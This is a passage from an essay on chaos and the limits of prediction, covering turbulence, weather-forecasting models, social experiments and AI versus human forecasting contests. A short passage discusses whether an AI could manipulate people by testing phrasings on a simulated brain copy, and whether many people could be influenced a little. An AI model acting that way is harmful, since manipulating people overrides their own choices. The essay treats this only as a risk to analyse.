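The ratio of one half is there to keep the arithmetic easy. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, derives a ratio from the standard theory of turbulence, in which the speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time an eddy takes to turn over once is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to size to the power 2/3. An eddy half as wide therefore turns over in 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, of the time. Assume that an error needs about one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide, and let τ be the time taken by the last step, which brings it to the largest eddies. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then takes

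T = τ · (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ.

If the last step takes three days, all the steps together take about eight. The ten largest steps, from eddies about a kilometre wide to ones a thousand kilometres wide, account for 99 per cent of that time. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than a kilometre would lengthen the forecast by only about 1 per cent.

The horizon formula fails here because it assumes that λ is the same for errors of every size. Valadão and colleagues replace it with a growth rate λ(δ) that depends on the size δ of the error. The horizon becomes

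T = ∫ dδ / (δ · λ(δ)), taken from e₀ to the tolerance.

When λ is constant, the integral gives the earlier logarithm, which grows without limit as e₀ shrinks. In turbulence, λ(δ) is roughly c/δ² for some constant c, so the integral is about (tolerance² − e₀²) / (2c). Even when e₀ is zero, this is only tolerance² / (2c). *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) makes the general point that the horizon is strictly finite whenever the growth rate rises fast enough as errors get smaller.

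Air is slightly viscous, which smooths out the smallest eddies. Errors below that size grow at a constant rate again, so in theory a forecaster could still predict further ahead by measuring more finely. Valadão and colleagues give a formula for the precision required. For a wind of 10 metres a second and eddies a kilometre across, predicting for one extra turnover of the largest eddies would mean dividing the starting error by a number more than 13,000 digits long. The random motion of air molecules would swamp the measurement long before it reached that precision.

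Lorenz's limit on prediction requires small movements to carry enough of the system's energy. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to the 1969 model is that its equation describes two-dimensional flow, while the results Lorenz emphasised assume that small eddies have a large share of the energy. Palmer accepts that the argument doesn't work for two-dimensional flow, and *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two dimensions the interaction of many movements can make the large ones *easier* to predict. For three dimensions, Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the limit strictly holds for the standard equations of fluid motion. The practical evidence is stronger. Palmer, Döring and Seregin conclude in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that simulations and working weather forecasts support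 the limit for errors of realistic size, although the effect comes and goes in the atmosphere.

The same reasoning may not apply to human affairs. A remark in a meeting may change a firm's plans, and the firm may then change its industry. If each smaller level ran faster in a steady ratio, knowing every remark in every meeting would hardly improve a forecast of the industry. But this conclusion depends on the steps shortening regularly enough for their sum to be finite, and there is no theory of organizations comparable to the theory of turbulence to show that they do.

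### What stays predictable

A forecaster who has lost track of the ball on the frictionless table still knows its speed exactly, even after a million bounces, because the ball never loses energy. Physicists call a quantity like this conserved, and chaos doesn't affect it.

Chaos often leaves averages predictable. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) describes what forecasters can still predict about the atmosphere when they can no longer predict day-to-day weather. The daily and seasonal cycles continue, and some influences on the weather, such as sea surface temperature, change much more slowly than the weather itself. A forecaster who knows that the sea is unusually warm can use the average weather of warm-sea years, which may be a better guide than the average of all years. Lorenz also distinguished forecasts of what will happen next from forecasts of how the averages would respond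 to a change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. A forecaster could predict that response correctly without being able to predict whether it will rain on a given day.

When a system's averages are predictable, a forecaster can describe it with a few large-scale variables and leave out the small, fast ones. This is called coarse-graining. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Coarse-graining matters for strategy because planners, like insurers, often need only the total.

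Heninger and Johnson describe two ways the averages themselves can shift unpredictably. In non-stationary chaos, the long-run statistics change over time in a way nobody can forecast. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, and a small difference at the start may decide which. Lorenz discussed similar cases in the climate. A system may keep one set of averages for a very long time and then switch to another, with no slow outside cause to give warning. Some scientists had conjectured that the Earth switches between ice ages and warm periods in this way.

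A chaotic system that switches between two states can mislead a careful forecaster. While it stays in one state, next year is easy to predict from this year. The longer that lasts, the more trustworthy the records look, but they contain little information about the other state. Lorenz noted that the same slow changes that make the next decade predictable also make it a poor sample of the long run. A typewriter maker in 1970 had decades of steady sales figures, but no analysis of them would have revealed when word processors would arrive. Even so, Heninger and Johnson point out that some patterns persist through the harder kinds of chaos, such as how energy is distributed among eddies of different sizes in a turbulent fluid.

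Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If errors in a simulated brain grow within a second, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. An AI then couldn't test thousands of sentences on the copy to find the one that would make the person obey. AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers on AI suppose.

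But persuasion seldom needs such detail. A shopkeeper can know that a discount brings in customers without knowing what each one will be thinking at noon. Chaos in the brain is a good reason to doubt that a person can be controlled exactly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that many people can be influenced a little. AI Impacts itself gives several reasons why people remain partly predictable: some brain processes aren't chaotic, others have steady averages, and we can often guess what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their place.

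### Are people already near the ceiling?

The calculations above show that some skills have a ceiling. As Sotala pointed out, this doesn't mean people are near it, and in pinball they aren't. A person judging by eye to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces, and the limit is about twelve.

On the other hand, predicting twelve bounces instead of two takes finer cameras and smoother disks rather than harder thinking, and a person with that equipment could run the same simple geometry on an ordinary computer. Pinball therefore gives some support to Barak and Edelman's view that people with good tools can keep up with AI, though it is a poor example of people being near the limit of prediction without those tools.

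AI Impacts contrasts pinball with chess, where people fall well short of the best possible play. Chaos theory helps identify tasks like predicting a pinball's path, but it doesn't show what share of a chief executive's work consists of such tasks. Much of that work may be closer to chess.

Critics also object that the argument from chaos would rule out human plans that have succeeded. In its simplest form, the argument is that plans depend on predictions, chaotic systems are unpredictable, and chaotic systems are everywhere, so no AI could carry out an ambitious long-range plan. The same reasoning applies equally to humans, yet people have landed on the Moon and wiped out smallpox, both of which took years and involved plenty of unpredictable weather and politics.

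The argument from chaos would rule out the Moon landing along with a powerful AI unless it also assumes that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world that is worth finding. That assumption would be very hard to prove, and no one has come close. A proof would have to allow for the progress that human scientists will presumably keep making, and show that an AI couldn't plan around the chaotic parts of the world or make them less chaotic.

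The objection refutes the view that chaos makes superintelligence harmless. It is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who say that there are undoubtedly many tasks at which an AI could far surpass people, and claim only that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems. Barak and Edelman can also accept that people achieve a great deal, since they expect people with AI tools to continue to do so.

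The objection also doesn't show that much regularity is left to find. Forecasts can keep failing until someone has one good idea, as happened with Halley's comet, or they can fail because the system is chaotic, as with the weather. A forecaster who can't predict an industry ten years ahead may be in either position, and can't use the mathematics of chaos to find out which without measuring how fast their errors grow.

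## What weather forecasting shows about the limit

Every day, meteorologists compare their forecasts for the whole planet with the weather that follows, so they can measure how fast their errors grow. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, 2015) count this as an advantage over many other sciences, because forecasters know exactly how often they fail and can test any proposed improvement. Forecasters also know the equations that govern the air, and they have satellites and some of the world's largest computers. If extra computation and learning can greatly improve predictions of a chaotic system, the improvement should appear in the record of weather forecasts.

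Meteorologists usually score a forecast on its map of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up. The score measures how well the forecast's differences from the seasonal average match the real ones. A perfect match scores 100 per cent, and a forecast with no relation to the real pattern scores around zero. Meteorologists call a forecast useful while its score stays above 60 per cent.

### A day per decade

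Alley, Emanuel and Zhang reported in *Advances in weather prediction* (2019) that a five-day forecast had become as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, and that useful forecasts reached nine or ten days ahead. Bauer and colleagues likewise put the gain at about a day per decade. The gain came from satellites, faster computers running more detailed models, and better ways of fitting the models to incoming observations. Computers became exponentially faster over those decades, while useful forecasts lengthened by a roughly constant amount each decade. The horizon formula predicts this pattern, because each extra day requires dividing the starting error by the same factor.

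An AI model has since made about ten years' progress in one step. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's cyclone model, which US forecasters used in the 2025 hurricane season, predicts a storm's path, strength and winds three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. That is a gain of only one day, though a large one by the field's standards. The model was trained on records of the global weather and nearly 5,000 past storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can run 1,000 versions of the same storm and see how often the dangerous outcomes occur.

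The model has also done well at forecasting storms in real time. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30 per cent smaller, but it was only about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength. Its lead on paths was most noticeable at four and five days. That is still a medium horizon for a storm, so Barak and Edelman would expect skill to matter most there.

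The centre's human forecasters still help by keeping forecasts steady, even when that makes them less accurate. The model's predicted path for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, was more accurate than the official forecast but at first shifted far more. Lowry explains that forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy because people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. These forecasters already work with the model, and Google DeepMind has released its code and trained weights, so other weather services can have the extra day of warning too.

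### Where the two weeks came from

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report that Jule Charney and others wrote for the US National Academy of Sciences. Many other accounts credit Lorenz's 1969 theory of errors that spread from small eddies to large ones. Charney's group experimented with the first computer models of the whole atmosphere, particularly one that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built in Los Angeles. Small errors in that model doubled about every five days. At that rate, an error doubles 2.8 times in two weeks and grows about sevenfold. The two-week estimate therefore fits a forecast that starts with an error about a seventh of the size that would make it useless.

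Other estimates at the time were longer. Joseph Smagorinsky, who ran a rival model, concluded the limit was at least three weeks, and Lorenz's own work suggested perhaps three. Shen and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips keep getting denser at a steady rate. Both are reasonable extrapolations from limited evidence rather than laws of physics.

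Much better models later gave a similar answer. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used the forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a leading forecasting centre. They treated the model as the real atmosphere and ran it repeatedly from slightly different starting states. In one set of runs, the differences between starting states were as large as the uncertainty in present-day measurements. In the other, they were a tenth as large, which is probably a smaller uncertainty than any future observing system will achieve.

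The smaller starting errors extended useful forecasts by up to five days, from about ten to about fifteen, but helped much less with small-scale weather such as thunderstorms. The model's ordinary forecast from 24 December 2015 missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe fifteen days later. When the researchers changed the starting state by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, the model predicted extreme cold over most of the United States instead.

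If dividing the starting error by ten extends the forecast range by five days, errors must double about every day and a half, more than three times as fast as in the 1966 model. The old estimate of the limit held up partly by luck, because errors grow faster than Charney's group thought but forecasts can also start from much smaller ones.

Palmer points out that nobody knows whether the limit strictly holds for the equations of fluid motion, so Kerry Emanuel, who worked on the 2019 study, went too far when he told Penn State that Lorenz had proved that a horizon exists and lies at around two weeks. Estimates of the limit also vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) lists estimates from detailed simulations of 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their random errors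 and keeps a little skill for up to about 23 days. Most such estimates come from comparing a model with itself, so their accuracy depends on how closely the model resembles the atmosphere.

### Thirty-three days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead a model could forecast real weather from the best possible starting state. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They ran forecasts from the recorded state of the atmosphere at midnight and noon on every day of 2020, for a total of 732 starting points.

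They then compared each forecast with the actual weather and traced the error back through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced it. They made those changes, reran the forecast and repeated the process, first for two days of weather and then for longer and longer stretches, up to fourteen days. The final changes were typically about as large as ordinary errors in the weather record.

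The forecasts' average squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting points, Vonich and Hakim extended the process to 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the 60 per cent threshold for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method used the weather that followed to choose each starting state. Later weather contains very precise information about earlier weather, for the same reason that a pinball's bounces reveal where it started. Each bounce on the pinball table multiplies a small difference at least fivefold, so a player who has watched eight bounces can work out where the ball started about 400,000 times more precisely than by looking at it. In both cases, the information arrives too late for the forecast.

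GraphCast is chaotic too, and small differences between two of its forecasts double about once a day. When Vonich and Hakim used standard computer numbers, which hold about seven digits, rounding errors made it pointless to go much past two weeks. To reach 32 days, they had to switch to numbers with about sixteen digits, and then they ran out of computer memory. Even seven digits is far more precise than any instrument can measure, including the thermometers on weather balloons.

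Without hindsight, a forecaster could get only a small part of this benefit. On average, the corrections strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, but adding this average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Most of the remaining benefit depended on corrections specific to each day. Within a day or two, the corrections to temperature and wind bore little resemblance to the earlier ones, so Monday's would be little help on Thursday.

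The corrections also helped much less when Vonich and Hakim gave the same improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its error fell by 21 per cent at four days, when the benefit was largest, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts became worse. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had suggested that the benefit carried over almost completely.

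If the changes had only corrected errors in the weather record, any good model should have gained about as much from them as GraphCast did. Many of the changes must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Part of the gap has more ordinary causes, such as GraphCast starting from two snapshots of the atmosphere while Pangu-Weather can use only one.

Vonich and Hakim still think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for about a month. They argue that GraphCast was forecasting real weather and had to match about sixty times as many numbers as they could adjust, so it was very unlikely to fit them all by accident. The strengthened tropical circulation also agrees with evidence from weather balloons.

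However, someone who already knows how the weather turned out may be able to find a tiny change to the starting state that leads even a faulty model to that outcome. The experiment proves that there are starting states from which GraphCast can forecast skillfully for a month. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that it is still an open question whether anyone could identify those states before the month is over.

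### Forecasting better by leaving things out

AI models trained on about forty years of past weather now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Some scientists once thought that learning to forecast from past weather alone was hopeless. The obvious method was to find a day in the records that closely resembled today and see what happened next. By one estimate, finding a close enough match for the whole globe would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models don't need a matching day, because they learn a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next.

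In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) connect this success to an apparent defect of AI weather models. In detailed physics-based simulations, the smallest errors grow fastest, as Lorenz's theory requires. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this behaviour. AI weather models are chaotic but lack this effect, and in most of them a tiny error grows at about the same rate as a larger one.

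Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the success and the defect to coarse-graining. The weather records that AI models learn from divide the air into boxes tens of kilometres wide, and many models use only one snapshot every 6 or 24 hours, so individual clouds and gusts don't appear. A model can learn from these records how clouds usually affect a storm, but it never simulates a cloud, so an error about one cloud can't grow into an error about the storm.

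The researchers tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that serves as a simplified model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale weather. They trained neural networks of identical design on different versions of the data. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time interval showed something like the butterfly effect. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at intervals ten times as long, didn't, and they predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately. In these networks, small errors grew at about an eighth of the true system's rate.

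The smaller Lyapunov exponent belongs to the network. The toy atmosphere's own exponent is unchanged, so the atmosphere is no more predictable than before. If errors in the starting state were the only problem, the network's forecasts would last eight times as long. But the fast variables left out of the network still affect the slow ones, and the network accounts only for their usual effect.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off with real weather. Its developers trained four versions, which move the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version on its own. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Small errors in the 1-hour version also grew rapidly, much as they do in physics-based simulations.

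The 1-hour version might do worse only because it builds on its own output 24 times a day, so its mistakes accumulate. Results from the toy atmosphere suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since networks that were given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest interval. Hourly detail doesn't always ruin a forecast, either. *WeatherNext 3* describes a newer Google DeepMind model that gives hourly forecasts on a finer grid and has set a record for medium-range skill.

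AI models can also forecast backwards, which is a stranger sign of the missing detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one to work out yesterday's weather from today's and found that it was useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching model trained to run forwards. The ordinary equations of the atmosphere fail almost immediately when a computer runs them backwards, because the computer would have to recreate differences that friction has smoothed out, rather like unstirring milk from coffee. The AI model leaves out the small movements, so it has much less to recreate.

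In September 2026, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues published tests of four newer AI models in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. These models produce many different forecasts from the same start to show the range of what might happen. The researchers compared 50 five-day forecasts from each model with those of the European centre's physics-based model. In all four AI models, disagreement between the forecasts spread from small patterns to large ones, as it should, but the models had difficulty reproducing its fast early growth at small scales. The evidence for this failure is limited because all the forecasts started on a single date and, for patterns about 400 kilometres wide, three of the models began with disagreement already near its maximum. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts, had much room for disagreement to grow at that scale, and the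 disagreement did not grow.

Leaving out small-scale weather may also make forecasts less accurate in unusual conditions. AI models have trouble with extremes worse than any in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing physics is part of the reason. A model that has learned how clouds usually affect storms could be badly wrong about a storm in which they have a different effect.

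### Different limits for different questions

The weather has no single predictability limit. Bauer and colleagues give a rough one for each kind of forecast:

| What the forecast is about | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Small-scale events | Hours to days |
| High-impact weather, such as a major storm | 1–2 weeks |
| Large-scale patterns, and changes from one to another | A month |
| Departures from normal in the global circulation | A season |

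Forecasters can also predict the sea temperatures of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, three or four months ahead. At longer horizons, they have to average over more space and time to find anything predictable. GraphCast's 33 days look less revolutionary when compared with this table. Vonich and Hakim used a version of the model with grid boxes about 100 kilometres wide and measured its skill on the large-scale pressure pattern, for which Bauer and colleagues had already suggested a limit of about a month.

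A claim that nobody can forecast beyond some horizon is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is being forecast. This matters for step 2 of the argument against AI's long-range advantage. A general planning a landing needs to know the wind on a particular beach on a particular morning, while a grain trader may need only the chance of a dry summer. A strategist who can choose plans that depend on the second kind of fact has a longer horizon than one whose plans depend on the first, even though both face the same atmosphere.

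Working out which details to ignore also takes skill. Most meteorologists believed that forecasting a cyclone's strength well required a very fine grid. Google DeepMind's model uses boxes 28 kilometres wide, about a hundred times coarser than traditional models, and the company says nobody fully understands why it does so well. This counts against the idea that human experts, even with excellent data and decades of practice, had already found nearly all the useful patterns.

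Finding more predictability has still extended forecasts by only a modest amount of time. If a government secretly learned to identify Vonich and Hakim's starting states in advance, it could foresee the broad pattern of the coming month's weather. That would give it a valuable advantage in farming, energy and war, but it would know little more than its rivals about the weather a year ahead.

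## Predicting politics, markets and people

Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air, and publishing a storm's forecast path doesn't change its course. Political and economic forecasters have neither advantage. Nobody has written down the equations of a country, or even a full list of the variables that would describe its state, so nobody can calculate its Lyapunov exponent. No theorem shows that society is chaotic, so people who call it that are drawing an analogy with the weather. The analogy may be good, but human affairs are also hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with chaos.

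### People who read the forecast

Suppose that 1,000 drivers would cross a bridge on an ordinary morning, and that one of them stays away for every two drivers that a traffic app forecasts. If the app forecasts 1,000 drivers, only 500 come. The app's makers can allow for this if they know how drivers respond. They need a forecast f that comes true once everyone has read it:

f = 1,000 − f/2, which gives f ≈ 667.

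Now suppose that all the drivers stay away if the forecast is above 600 and all come if it isn't. Any number the app publishes will then be wrong. For example, nobody comes if it forecasts 1,000, and everybody comes if it forecasts zero. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but acting on the forecast may reveal it.

Traders reveal their forecasts whenever they trade. If shares rose every January, people would buy them in December and the January rise would shrink. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff checked 97 patterns that researchers had found in share returns. Trading on these patterns earned 26 per cent less between the end of the original data and publication than it had in that data, and 58 per cent less after publication. Some of the patterns were probably flukes, which would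 explain part of the fall, but traders who had read the research probably caused much of the rest. An AI that found a new pattern could profit from it until its own trades and those of imitators eroded it.

Rare events such as pandemics and financial crashes pose a different problem. They matter a great deal but happen too seldom for anyone to learn their frequency from experience. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 90 per cent chance of not happening in a decade (0.99¹⁰). After ten years without the event, a forecaster who always put the chance at zero will have a slightly better record than one who correctly put it at 1 per cent.

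### Hit songs and school grades

Interaction among people can make an outcome unpredictable even to someone who knows everyone's tastes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

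Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and visitors were assigned to worlds at random, yet different songs became hits in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" finished first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that people liked best when choosing on their own seldom flopped, and the ones they liked least seldom became hits, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. A few early downloads, which depended partly on luck, attracted more. A perfect survey of visitors' tastes would not have identified the winner in advance, although forecasting would presumably have been much easier after the first few hundred downloads.

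In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed popularity ranking partway through, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. Many songs kept some of their false success, though the best ones gradually recovered. Someone may therefore be able to make a song a hit by manipulating its apparent popularity, even if they can't predict which songs will become hits on their own.

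Salganik also helped to organise the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes how 160 teams of researchers received data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's first nine years. The teams had to predict six facts about the family when the child was 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

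The best entries predicted grades and material hardship with only about 20 per cent less squared error than guessing the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, the reduction was about 5 per cent. A simple statistical model with four variables, including the mother's education and the same outcome measured at age nine, did almost as well.

This result fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that elaborate methods lose most of their lead over simple ones at long horizons. But it doesn't prove that the children's futures were unpredictable. The data may have left out whatever mattered most, such as a good teacher, and 4,200 families is a small sample for learning the effects of 13,000 variables.

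### Experts against simple rules

In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and he began to collect and check their predictions (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). By 2003, he had more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts. Many were estimates of how likely something, such as a country's military spending, was to rise, fall or stay about the same.

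The results appeared in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did better than students who had read only a short briefing, but worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. Formal statistical models did better still. The Long Now Foundation, where Tetlock gave a talk on the book, summarises the finding more harshly, saying that the pundits were no better than a "dart-throwing chimp".

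The Good Judgment Project later found that some people forecast much better than this. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than the rest, who were already well above average. They were also more open-minded, updated their forecasts more often, and benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. An AI could have most of these advantages, and people could copy several of them.

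Tetlock advises picking questions of middling difficulty, which is sensible for forecasters with limited time and for organisers who want to find out who is good. But a tournament made up of such questions falls near the peak of Barak and Edelman's curve, where the gap between forecasters should be widest, so its results may not apply to a question about the politics of 2045.

### How to measure skill

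Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides a convenient example of scoring. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with the prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, for 16 US Senate races the day before the election. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability p that a forecaster gave and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

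Brier score = average of (p − o)².

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52 per cent chance, while Polymarket's price implied 43 per cent. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. Over all 16 races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket averaged 0.101. These averages count Alaska as a Democratic win, although that race was still undecided when the firm published them.

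A skill score shows what share of a baseline's error the forecaster has removed:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

The superforecasters' skill is 1 − 0.086/0.25, or about 66 per cent, against a coin toss, and Polymarket's is about 60 per cent. The superforecasters' skill drops to 1 − 0.086/0.101, or about 15 per cent, when Polymarket is the baseline. The same forecasts can therefore look excellent or only slightly useful, depending on the baseline. The percentages in the Fragile Families Challenge are also skill scores, with the average outcome as the baseline.

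The superforecasters' lead is also weaker evidence than 16 races might suggest. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of it, and Iowa, Ohio and Michigan together account for nearly three-quarters. The superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did in all three states, and the Democrats had a good year everywhere. A forecaster who was simply a little more optimistic about the party would have gained in all three.

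### AI forecasters catch up

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that chance decides much of what happens in politics, and that trained people already forecast nearly as well as possible.

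At the time, the best people were well ahead. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The organisers choose the bots by their results on a separate set of questions. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, so they are close to the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the bots have done since 2024.

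On a yes-or-no question, the contest's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the professionals' probability was typically 22 per cent higher, for example 61 per cent against the bots' 50.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Professionals' typical lead in probability |
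|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer gap is far too small to show which team was better. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

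AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots were first, fourth and fifth on 20 August. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, they finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that builds such bots, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

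ForecastBench, another contest, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be distinguished from superforecasters by their accuracy. Some of the contest's questions ask about regularly updated figures, such as share prices, and computers have an advantage in looking these up. The others come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events. A system built by the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on these, though not by enough to rule out luck.

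Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasters, objected in *Not So Fast*, and some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, largely working alone. The institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. AI systems can also see the betting prices for some questions, and one older model's forecasts followed those prices almost exactly. In a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, an AI did about as well as the market and, by its own explanation, relied on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have regularly beaten the market on those decisions.

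The firm also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction now looks less secure. AI has caught up with teams of trained people without clearly passing them. That would happen if both were near the skill ceiling, but it would also happen for a season or two if AI were overtaking them.

### How much room is left above people?

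*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best people. It starts from a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, that suggests otherwise. The study found that betting markets were only 3 per cent more accurate than a simple statistical model at predicting American football results, and 6 per cent more accurate at predicting films' box office takings.

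The reply is that sports leagues try to keep matches uncertain, with rules such as salary caps that stop rich teams from buying all the best players, while nobody does the same for world politics. On Metaculus, whose questions are mostly political, professional forecasters' Brier scores are 0.13 better than a naive baseline, while the best football forecasts are only 0.04 better. So more can be predicted in politics than in football, and forecasters already predict a good deal of it.

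The essay then estimates how much further an ideal AI might go. If skilled people have set a betting market at 50 per cent for an event that will happen, the AI's forecast would be 54 per cent on average, assuming AI improves on the best people by as much as betting markets improved on simple models. The forecast would be 62 per cent if the improvement is as large as the gap between top human players and the best possible play in chess. By the essay's own account, several of the inputs are guesses. Both estimates give AI a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

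A strategist also needs conditional forecasts, which are harder than the forecasts these contests usually involve. Knowing the chance that a rival will cut its prices is less useful than knowing how that chance would change if you cut yours first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

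These forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. So the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times, which shows the range of possible outcomes and the effect of that decision.

### Does the gap narrow with time?

All the contests that AI won or tied in 2026 consist mainly of questions that are answered within months. The argument against AI's long-range advantage is about years and decades. If it is right, the lead of better forecasters over worse ones should shrink as the horizon grows. To test this, researchers would need to have AI systems and people answer the same questions at several horizons and compare the gap in accuracy at each. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for horizons of several years.

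ForecastBench may eventually show whether AI's advantage shrinks at longer horizons. It collects forecasts of regularly updated figures at horizons from a week to ten years. But the contest began in 2024, so its first three-year results will arrive in 2027 and will concern AI models that are long out of date. Nobody will be able to score today's systems on three-year questions until late 2029. The institute's July announcement also combined the horizons it could score, so it doesn't show whether AI does relatively better on short questions.

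Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists predictions by experts, the public and three AI companies in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Readers can sort the predictions by horizon, so they should be able to make a small comparison once enough of the events have happened.

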